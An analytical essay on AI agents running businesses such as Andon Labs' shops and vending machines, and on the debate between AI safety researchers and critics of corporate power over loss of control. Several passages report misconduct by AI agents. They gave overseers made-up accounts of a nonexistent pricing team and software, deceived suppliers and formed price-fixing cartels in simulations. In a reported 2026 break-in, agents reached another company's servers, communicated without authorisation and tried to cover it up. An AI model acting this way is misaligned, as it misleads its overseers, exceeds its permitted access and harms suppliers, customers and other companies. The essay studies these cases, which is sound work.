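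Customers who set out to exploit these agents did a lot of damage. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices in which two agents started with $1,000 and ran out of money after buying, among other things, a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods in total. But according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

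Andon Labs then had an AI agent run a whole shop. In 2026 the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a bank card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff. After four months the shop, Andon Market, was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Kaia Rivera, who worked there, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

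In August, news outlets reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then forgotten it. It made the recommendation after people at Andon Labs told it to look for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

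These were unusual businesses. *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (Observer, 2026) describes Andon Market as a way to test AI rather than to earn a retail profit, and *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls it a marketing tool for Andon Labs. Andon Labs also gave an agent what *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls full operational authority over a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the business had no human "decision-makers". But an owner that can afford to lose $62,000 to learn something faces much less pressure than an ordinary shopkeeper to cut back on checking the AI's work.

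### Telling drift from incompetence

Most of what went wrong in these shops was incompetence, which shows up in the measure the owner is watching. Luna, for example, was told to make a profit and made a loss. An agent that drifts does well on that measure without doing what the owner wants. Better AI should reduce incompetence, but it could make drift worse.

A few incidents did have some elements of drift. A customer persuaded the agent running one vending machine to include scores for "trust" and "business" in its messages. Andon Labs thought the agent then gave far more weight to these scores than to profit. It gave one customer top marks on both while selling him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and during the same promotion it offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, so the scores misled it only temporarily.

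Agents also gave their overseers false reports. When Petersson asked one who made sure that prices were fair, it described a pricing team that did not exist and gave four names. Another agent made up a piece of software that it said filled its Amazon basket, and kept describing it in detail after a co-founder of Andon Labs accused it of lying. Andon Labs interpreted nearly all such deception as an attempt to please customers, and saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown. But a landlord that relied on its agent's reports would be misled whatever the agent's motive.

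Andon Market is a milder example. *On Running a Real Business*, an essay in the voice of the shop's AI manager, says the manager makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when stuck. This may be true, but the essay doesn't show how often people step in, and the dismissal in August took more human help than the headlines suggested.

### More capable agents in a simulated market

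Simulations can show what happens when agents become competent. In Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Earlier that year, Futurism had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000.

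The agents earned some of this money dishonestly. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. None of the three colluded with competitors, but some earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies in order to control the competitor's prices.

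Whether this counts as drift depends on what the owner wants. The test rewards a high bank balance, so agents that cheat suppliers to raise it are doing what the test rewards. An owner who cares only about money would be well served at other people's expense, as critics of corporate power expect. But if the owner wants to run a lawful business, the agent would be scoring well by doing things the owner would forbid, and the owner might not find out until a regulator contacted them.

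It is less clear whether competition favours dishonest agents. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, so a company choosing models only by earnings might have picked a worse-behaved one. Yet the best-behaved agents do not always lose. GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 when they competed directly, and it was honest with suppliers and refunded customers, although it joined price cartels.

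These results also come from simulations, where no real people are harmed if a supplier loses money, and an agent that recognises this may behave differently in a real business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gave a similar warning after Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and reached a balance of $11,182. The simulations show that capable agents can find dishonest ways to raise a score, but not how often they would do so if a real owner were checking their work.

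### Whether the law requires human directors

Company law makes it difficult to remove people from a firm completely. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human, so an AI system cannot sit on the board, though the board may let it do almost everything else.

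Companies with looser legal rules leave more room for AI control. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubted that courts would accept this, and under many state laws a company dissolves if it stays without members for long. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that let certain companies be managed by algorithm, provided that people could change the code.

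An AI-run firm can comply with all these rules by keeping a human director who signs whatever the agent proposes. English law also requires directors to exercise independent judgement, but a judge would usually check this only after something had gone wrong. The rules still guarantee that a person with legal powers and duties is in charge. Fortune noted, for example, that the formal employer of Andon Market's workers is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. But the rules do not ensure that the person in charge understands the business.

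### What the economics of managers cannot settle

The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2019 that Christiano's scenario was a principal-agent problem on an enormous scale. *Agency rents* are the extra benefits that people can extract because their employers cannot fully observe or control them. Hanson saw nothing in the economic research to suggest that these rents become enormous when the person hired is much cleverer than the employer. Patients, for example, choose surgeons who know far more than they do, and usually do better when the surgeon is more skilful.

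Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They concluded that this literature offered little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. In their reading, the scenario does not require AI agents to take enormous rents from their owners, because the largest losses fall on people outside that relationship. For example, a company whose AI manipulates its customers might serve its shareholders very well.

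Carlier and Davidson also found that the economists' models fit AI poorly. The models rarely cover an employer who is much less capable than the person hired. They usually assume that courts can enforce contracts and that people work for pay. A surgeon who harms patients can lose her licence and her income, but neither threat does much to deter an AI agent.

Safety researchers therefore can't settle whether AI-run firms will drift by citing the principal-agent problem, nor can Hanson by citing the mild results of existing models of it. The strongest part of his case is probably competition. A landlord who suspects an AI agent of exploiting them can hire one from another developer, which limits how much any agent can take. Competition works less well if the agents cooperate against their owners, and the price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations shows that some models will at least cooperate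 against customers.

### If the AI obeys

A better reply for critics of corporate power would be to accept that AI will run companies and argue that it will serve its owners more faithfully than people do. Human staff also cause drift when they take long lunches, look after their own departments, leak documents or refuse orders, and an obedient AI workforce would do none of this.

Davidson returned to the subject with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report about how a small group could use AI to take control of a country. They argued that even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders who could replace these people with AI systems would no longer need their consent. They were especially concerned about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access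 to the most powerful AI. They said the heads of AI companies were among those who might attempt a coup.

The same reasoning applies to the clerks and lawyers who can refuse to help the landlord with an illegal eviction. Replacing them with obedient agents would harm the tenants by giving the landlord more control over its company. Making AI obedient could therefore reduce the danger that safety researchers describe and increase the one that critics of corporate power describe.

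This reply supports the corporate-power view only if developers can make AI reliably obedient, which the objection disputes. Even if they can, the owners could still lose control of the firm to its chief executive. At a company with thousands of shareholders, the AI agents would take their daily orders from him. If he told them to hide a loss from the board, no accountant would be there to object, and the separation of ownership from control that Berle and Means described would widen.

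Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and have outsiders check them for secret loyalties. A company's owners could ask for similar safeguards, such as agents that follow the chief executive's instructions about rents but refuse to falsify the accounts the directors read.

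## Critics who deny the trajectory and critics who set it aside

Safety researchers often complain that critics of corporate power deny the *capability trajectory*, the expected rise of AI ability to the point where developers can no longer oversee their own systems. The critics' defenders reply that the critics merely think other things are more urgent. The two sides disagree about what particular critics wrote, so reading those critics can mostly settle the dispute.

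### A test with three findings

Suppose the tenants of the forty thousand flats form a union, and a member asks whether the landlord could lose control of the software that acts as its letting agent. One union official answers that software does what its owner tells it and always will. Another says the landlord may well lose control one day, but the union has to deal first with the evictions due on Thursday. A third wishes nobody had raised the question, because a judge who hears about an agent out of control may overlook the landlord's responsibility for the evictions.

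*Denial* is the claim that AI will not escape its owners' control. *Deferral* is the claim that this possibility is too distant or uncertain to act on. The *harmful-talk objection* is the claim that discussing it does damage.

If the landlord's staff tried to stop the agent tomorrow and failed, the official who denied that this could happen would have been wrong. The one who deferred it could consistently say that the time to act had come. The one who objected to the talk could maintain that objection, since a true statement can still mislead a judge. An author who makes only the harmful-talk objection has therefore not told readers whether the trajectory is real.

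Critics often use the words "hypothetical" and "speculative", which can describe something that cannot happen or something that has not happened yet. This makes it harder to tell whether a critic denies the trajectory or sets it aside. It is fairer to conclude that an author denies it only if the author argues against it or at least rejects it plainly.

### The test applied to five texts

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied three days later in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations,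 such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but complained that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power.

The four seemed to deny the risks in the letter, calling them "hypothetical" and its powerful digital minds "imaginary", but their statement gives no reason to think that AI will remain within its developers' control. They argued instead that language that inflates what AI can do persuades people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT and "misattributes agency" to a product when its builders should be accountable. They also insisted that the race to build larger systems is "not a preordained path" and that companies choose to run it for profit. This claim about who is responsible for the race would be true even if the race ended in a machine that nobody could oversee.

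Mitchell came closer to setting the trajectory aside when she told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. She was then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's servers three years later.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. According to a reader's notes, *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (2026), the book belongs to a movement that denies the trajectory, holding that most hopes and fears about AI rest on excitement about things that "won't come to pass". A review of *The AI Con* (2025) on the blog net.wars reports that Bender and Hanna accuse "doomers" of using fake scenarios to frighten people, and want researchers to move from speculative risks to present harms.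 Scroll.in reports that they also consider talk of paradise or extinction harmful. In its account, they think the people who predict either one share an almost religious faith in technology, which dominates the debate and leaves technology companies in charge of AI's development.

Bender and Hanna also question in their book whether the fear is sincere. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they say that people worried about humanity's future should be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but are instead building models that use ever more energy. This may be a fair complaint about the heads of AI companies, but it applies less well to people who want the companies to stop.

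In her best-known comment on the Hugging Face break-in, Gebru wrote on X that she had not spent decades on research to waste time explaining that the Cookie Monster was not real. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), she was answering a request to debunk one widely praised account of the incident that treated the agents too much like people, not responding to the investigators' reports. The Nation does say that Gebru and Bender regard much talk of AI risk as science fiction. But the joke, which looks like flat denial when quoted alone, does not show that Gebru thought no break-in had occurred or that nothing worse could follow.

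Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan provide the clearest case of deferral in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of fast.ai, an organisation that teaches machine learning. Leading AI scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan granted that the year's progress had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would "go rogue and wipe out humanity", but they did not consider this a global priority. They believed that most of the signatories themselves expected such a system to require a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee, and that existing AI was already causing harm.

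Lazar and his co-authors also pointed out that a person using AI could do most of what people fear from a rogue system, and do it sooner. They suspected that the rules the signatories wanted would strengthen the companies that had signed. So the essay sets the question of rogue AI aside for later and objects that talking about it does harm, but it does not deny the trajectory. Narayanan later developed a fuller position with Sayash Kapoor, treating AI as a normal technology whose effects spread slowly.

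Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, gave the most explicit argument for denying the trajectory. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he called AGI an illusion. In his view, people who fear it wrongly assume that a machine's intelligence can become unlimited in scope, that a machine can have motives independent of human direction, and that being better at calculation would give it unlimited physical power. Mueller also made the harmful-talk objection, arguing that the illusion distorts policy and distracts governments from problems they could solve.

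All these critics, except Gebru in her joke, object to discussion of the danger, which explains much of the confusion about what they believe. Readers may take the word "hype" to mean that the danger is unreal, when the author has only argued that discussing it helps the wrong people.

Critics who reject part of the objection may reject different premises. Bender and Hanna doubt that AI will become so capable. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. She supposed such a system for the sake of argument and denied that it would behave badly. Others accept that a system might behave badly but deny that anyone would have trouble switching it off.

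### How common these views are among AI experts

Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about beliefs of this kind in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which is deferral. Two forms of denial also had support, with 37 per cent agreeing that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own and 35 per cent that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed both with this and that AGI is too far away to worry about.

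Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that it will have no goals, that an off switch will be enough and that others exaggerate the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group also wanted AGI sooner, unlike Bender and Hanna, who do not want companies to build it at all. One respondent expressed the corporate-power view, writing that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". But the survey did not measure how many others held that view, so it cannot show what critics of corporate power in general believe about control.

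Field thought that unfamiliarity might explain some of the scepticism. Only 15 per cent of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for checking systems more capable than their overseers) said we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it and learn its vocabulary, so the worry may have come first. Field's own experiment gives this explanation some support. He gave participants one of four short readings, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and could not show that any of them changed people's minds. A single short reading is a weak test, but it might have had a larger effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

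The sample is a more serious problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only 87 reached the last third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work. That group's nine average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, rounded to the nearest hundredth, so they probably describe seven people. Field also collected the answers before the incidents of 2026. His figures are good evidence that both denial and deferral exist among people who know machine learning well, but they don't reliably show how common either is today.

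### Denial compared with the systems of late 2026

Critics who deny the trajectory are making forecasts, and some of these are now old enough to check. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024. A hostile review, *“The AI Con” Con*, summarises its thesis as the claim that AI is mostly useless. The reviewer says that the book's picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020, and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology.

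Whether or not this summary is fair, that thesis is indefensible now that AI writes much of the code at software companies. Developers still have to correct much of this code, but an unreliable AI system can be dangerous too.

The claim that AI has no motives of its own has held up better, though it helps the critics less than they may suppose. It could mean that AI has no feelings or desires like people's, and nothing that happened in 2026 refutes the view that machines don't feel. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of the break-in, which described agents as having "sacrificed" themselves and compared one to Alexander the Great. She points out that there is no evidence that an agent felt anything when it wrote "sacrifice". OpenAI's investigation attributed the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, extreme persistence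 and unauthorised communication with one another.

The claim could also mean that an AI system will not pursue anything its developer did not intend. The break-in contradicts this, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. Virginia Dignum, whose comments appear in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, argued that an artefact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests that its developers chose. On her view, deceptive behaviour is evidence of a poor safety case, not of a will emerging in the software. She may well be right about where the behaviour comes from, but a company can still lose control of its AI through its own mistake, just as a bank that chooses to pay its traders by the size of their bets can be ruined by them.

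Whether AGI will ever exist is still an open question. Some of Field's respondents doubted that today's methods could ever produce it, and only 27 per cent agreed that they could. One warned against extending lines on graphs, remarking that anyone who did this naively with past progress in computer chips would predict transistors smaller than the smallest length known to physics. Progress could stop before any system becomes too capable to oversee, but anyone who relies on it stopping in time, or on it continuing, needs a reason to expect that.

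Mueller's argument is therefore more useful against some versions of the objection than others. If he is right that intelligence has no unlimited form and cannot by itself provide physical power, the belief that any company's superintelligence would kill everyone is much harder to defend. But his argument does not refute the more modest claim that companies can lose control of their AI, since Knight Capital lost control of software that was not generally intelligent.

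### Whether people could stop before it was too late

Some critics who deny the trajectory are confident that people would notice the danger and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Their examples include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that AI was destroying humanity and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried about malicious use of AI. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the entire economy.

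Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument as a series of points at which people could still step in. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, give it resources and weapons, automate the economy completely, or shut the system down. They thought that the points after a superintelligence is built offer little protection, because it could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and persuade them to help it. This reply assumes almost everything that Mueller disputes. No off switch would stop a superintelligence defined as able to do anything a very clever being can imagine, but that definition is not evidence that any company will build one.

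The decisions before that point seem more promising, and both sides rely on them. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a stop at one of them. But these decisions belong mainly to companies, and critics of corporate power have always argued that companies will take almost any profitable risk. Critics who believe this cannot trust companies to stop in time unless something forces them to. Olson reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs months before the break-in and failed to act on them. She meant to blame the company, but a company that ignores such signs may also miss the moment to intervene.

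### When it is reasonable to ignore an uncertain harm

Deferring the concern does not depend on any claim about what AI can never do, so progress in AI alone cannot refute it. Whether deferral is reasonable depends on how likely and how large the harm would be, and on what acting now would achieve.

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule that would cost 10 million dollars. If AI agents are going to escape their owners' control, they will do a billion dollars' worth of damage, and the rule would prevent half of it. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of escape is greater than 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of 500 million dollars is 10 million. A legislature that puts the chance lower can reasonably ignore the danger. If the damage would be 100 billion dollars and the rule would still prevent half of it, the threshold falls to one in 5,000.

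In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accused the journal *Nature* of overlooking this in its 2023 editorial, which told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In his view, someone who wants to set the danger aside needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to examine it, just as a prosecutor needs a stronger case than the defence, because a mistake on that side does much more harm.

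Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but managers under pressure to launch overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. The example should interest critics of corporate power because it shows how an organisation's interests can lead it to ignore a technical danger. A company under similar pressure might play down the risk of losing control of its AI.

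The case for the safety rule also depends on how much of the possible harm it would prevent. If it would prevent only 1 per cent of a billion dollars' worth of damage, it would save at most 10 million dollars, which would barely justify the rule even if the danger were certain. Nobody knows how much a law passed today would restrain systems that do not exist yet. This may be the best point made by critics who call loss of control speculative. A law against unfair tenant screening, by contrast, can be tested on the screening programs that landlords already use.

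Suppose such a screening law would also cost 10 million dollars and would certainly save tenants 40 million. If the chance of losing control is 5 per cent and the damage would be a billion dollars, the safety rule saves 25 million on average. Both laws are worth more than they cost, so the legislature should pass both. If it has time for only one, it should choose the screening law. The priority claim can therefore be right even when dismissing the danger would be a mistake. If the damage would be 100 billion dollars, though, the legislature should choose the safety rule first.

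Lazar and his co-authors would answer that the legislature can deal with future risks once it learns more about them. Whether waiting is better depends on how likely a later rule is to come in time. Suppose everyone will know in a year whether the danger is real. Passing the rule now saves 25 million dollars on average and costs 10 million, for a net gain of 15 million. If a rule passed next year would still work, waiting gains 24.5 million on average, because 19 times in 20 the legislature never has to pay for the rule. But if there is only an even chance that next year's rule would come in time, waiting gains 12 million. In this example, waiting is better only if that chance is above 62 per cent.

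Deferral therefore depends heavily on getting a warning. The fast.ai essay points to a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate. Such an advance may be decades away, which supports deferral, but it would also arrive without warning. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the independent report about the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that she was not sure people would get such a clear warning again before it was too late, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could conceal the problem. A supporter of deferral could reply that the warning has now come and that governments should respond to it, which the position allows.

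Price considered the complaint that his principle would prohibit everything, because anyone can claim that anything might cause an enormous disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises an immense reward for handing over a wallet. Price replied that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but these probabilities are largely guesses by experts, who disagree enormously. He suggested the safety of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Hardly anyone could honestly claim to be that sure AI is safe. His principle gives a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't determine how much a legislature should spend on it.

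The fast.ai essay's remark about people who misuse AI leads to another reason for deferral, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. If AI can destroy humanity only with the help of human recklessness, malice or stupidity, reducing those failings would prevent the disaster. People already have good reasons to reduce them, so they have little need to study takeovers by machines.

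Swoboda and colleagues answered that some disasters might happen without any obvious failing, for example if separate research groups each took a sensible step and the results proved dangerous in combination. A defender could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but if every possible cause counts as a human failing, nobody can act on the advice to reduce human failings. Finding out which failings matter requires studying how a takeover might happen. The argument works much better as a reason to begin with measures that would help in either case, such as testing systems before release and requiring companies to report incidents.

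### Whether the talk distracts people

The most common version of the harmful-talk objection is that warnings about future machines distract people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues divided it into the claims that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist. Each of these effects is supposed to take attention away from present harm.

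The seven philosophers and researchers found little evidence for most of this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They accepted that some choices between present and future risks are unavoidable. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked much of the criticism they were assessing. Their case against the argument is reasonable, but they chose their examples from a short period, and a critic could find others.

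Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

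Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In every group in the final study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third and largest study found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*,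 a post on the forum LessWrong, Hoes announced the paper by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably not in favour of the safety researchers.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about other things. They can't show the effect of years of such headlines, and the strongest distraction may happen in institutions rather than in public opinion. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings, and a foundation has a limited budget. If talk of extinction takes up the hearings, the tenants get less of the committee's time even if every voter still cares about them. Testing this would require counting hearings, grants and inspectors before and after such warnings became common.

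Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argued that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for better ways to persuade the public to support regulation. If they are right, safety campaigners have their own reasons to talk about the harms that interest critics of corporate power.

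Other critics complain that the language of the warnings hides who is at fault. Olson argues that Patel's account distracts from OpenAI's human failures. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agrees and cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to Patel's language but granted that OpenAI's agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that developers must greatly improve how they test and contain such systems. It is useful to separate what the agents did from the language used to describe it, because a newspaper can report that an agent attacked a server without attributing human feelings to it.

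Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objected even to the word "hacking". He argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server, and that frightened observers had repeated the industry's story about how powerful its products are. If his description is correct, it makes OpenAI look worse, but it does not support the prediction that AI will keep serving its deployers' aims. A company that fails to restrict its agents has failed to control them, whether or not their actions are called hacking.

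### Whether the warnings are marketing

Bender made the best-known version of the marketing argument in 2023, when she wrote that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype". She reasoned that software capable of taking over the world must be amazing, so the warning advertises the product. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the practice "doom trolling". The Nation rejects the argument as an answer to the incidents of 2026 but still sees some logic in it, since the heads of AI companies have spoken for years about the dangers of what they are building and investors have kept funding them.

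A witness's motive to exaggerate affects how much weight their testimony deserves. Someone who sells locks has reason to exaggerate the risk of burglary, but that motive doesn't make burglary less common. Suppose a reader gives a danger a 5 per cent chance before she hears from any executive. She thinks an executive would warn the public nine times in ten if the danger were real and three times in ten if it were not. A warning should then raise her estimate to about 14 per cent. If she later learns that executives profit from alarm and would have given the warning nine times in ten either way, the warning is no longer evidence of the danger, and she should return to 5 per cent but has no reason to go lower.

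The argument also works only against people who gain from the alarm, such as a chief executive who is about to sell shares. It is weak against Jacob Coxon because, as The Nation points out, nobody explained how an employee who condemns a company on his way out is doing its marketing. It has no force against Yoshua Bengio's reasoning about loopholes, which readers can check without trusting him. Many of those who profit most from AI have dismissed the alarm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, told an interviewer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

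If the warnings are meant as advertising, they have not made the public like AI more. The Nation cites a Pew survey in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. But executives may care more about investors than about the public, and most about regulation. The fast.ai essay made a stronger argument when it warned against people who want to profit from a danger and also be trusted to control it. An executive can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still propose a law that would also keep out competitors.

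After the Hugging Face break-in, it was partly possible to check OpenAI's account against witnesses with less of an interest in the matter. OpenAI first described some agents that had escaped during a test. Later disclosures, including a much more detailed report by outside researchers, revealed about 1,200 agents and an attempt to cover up what they had done. The researchers were not completely independent, since OpenAI had invited them in, but neither they nor Coxon stood to gain from selling shares by making the company's oversight look so poor.

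## Critics who accept rising capability

Some critics accept that AI will become far more capable but argue that companies can still control it by taking ordinary precautions. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the fast.ai essay, made the fullest case for this view with his fellow Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Both transformed society over decades, and people stayed in charge of them. They predicted that people would stay in charge of AI too, partly because a growing share of jobs would consist of controlling it.

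### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI letting agent might be capable of devising a perfect fraud, but if it can only suggest rents to a clerk, it has no power to rob the landlord. It gains that power once the landlord gives it the company's bank passwords.

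Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rising capability leads to loss of control only if it first gives AI systems more power. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they try to ensure that it would use power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep power from it, which an owner could try to do even if nobody ever learns to make AI trustworthy.

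Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would far outperform people. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor saw AI as another such tool, so they thought AI systems should be compared with people who use AI. They thought there were few real-world tasks like chess, where a person can hardly improve on the program's choices. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

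The comparison assumes that the AI helping people is independent of the AI they are checking, which was not true of the two agents that ran Anthropic's shop. It also depends heavily on the forecast about persuasion, because an AI that could talk the landlord's staff into anything could get the bank passwords by asking for them.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to hand over authority to AI slowly enough to have time to find problems. Developers have to turn a new AI method into a product, and then people have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but people used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

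Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

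Experiences like this make organisations cautious, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected that any system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagined a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before it could threaten anyone.

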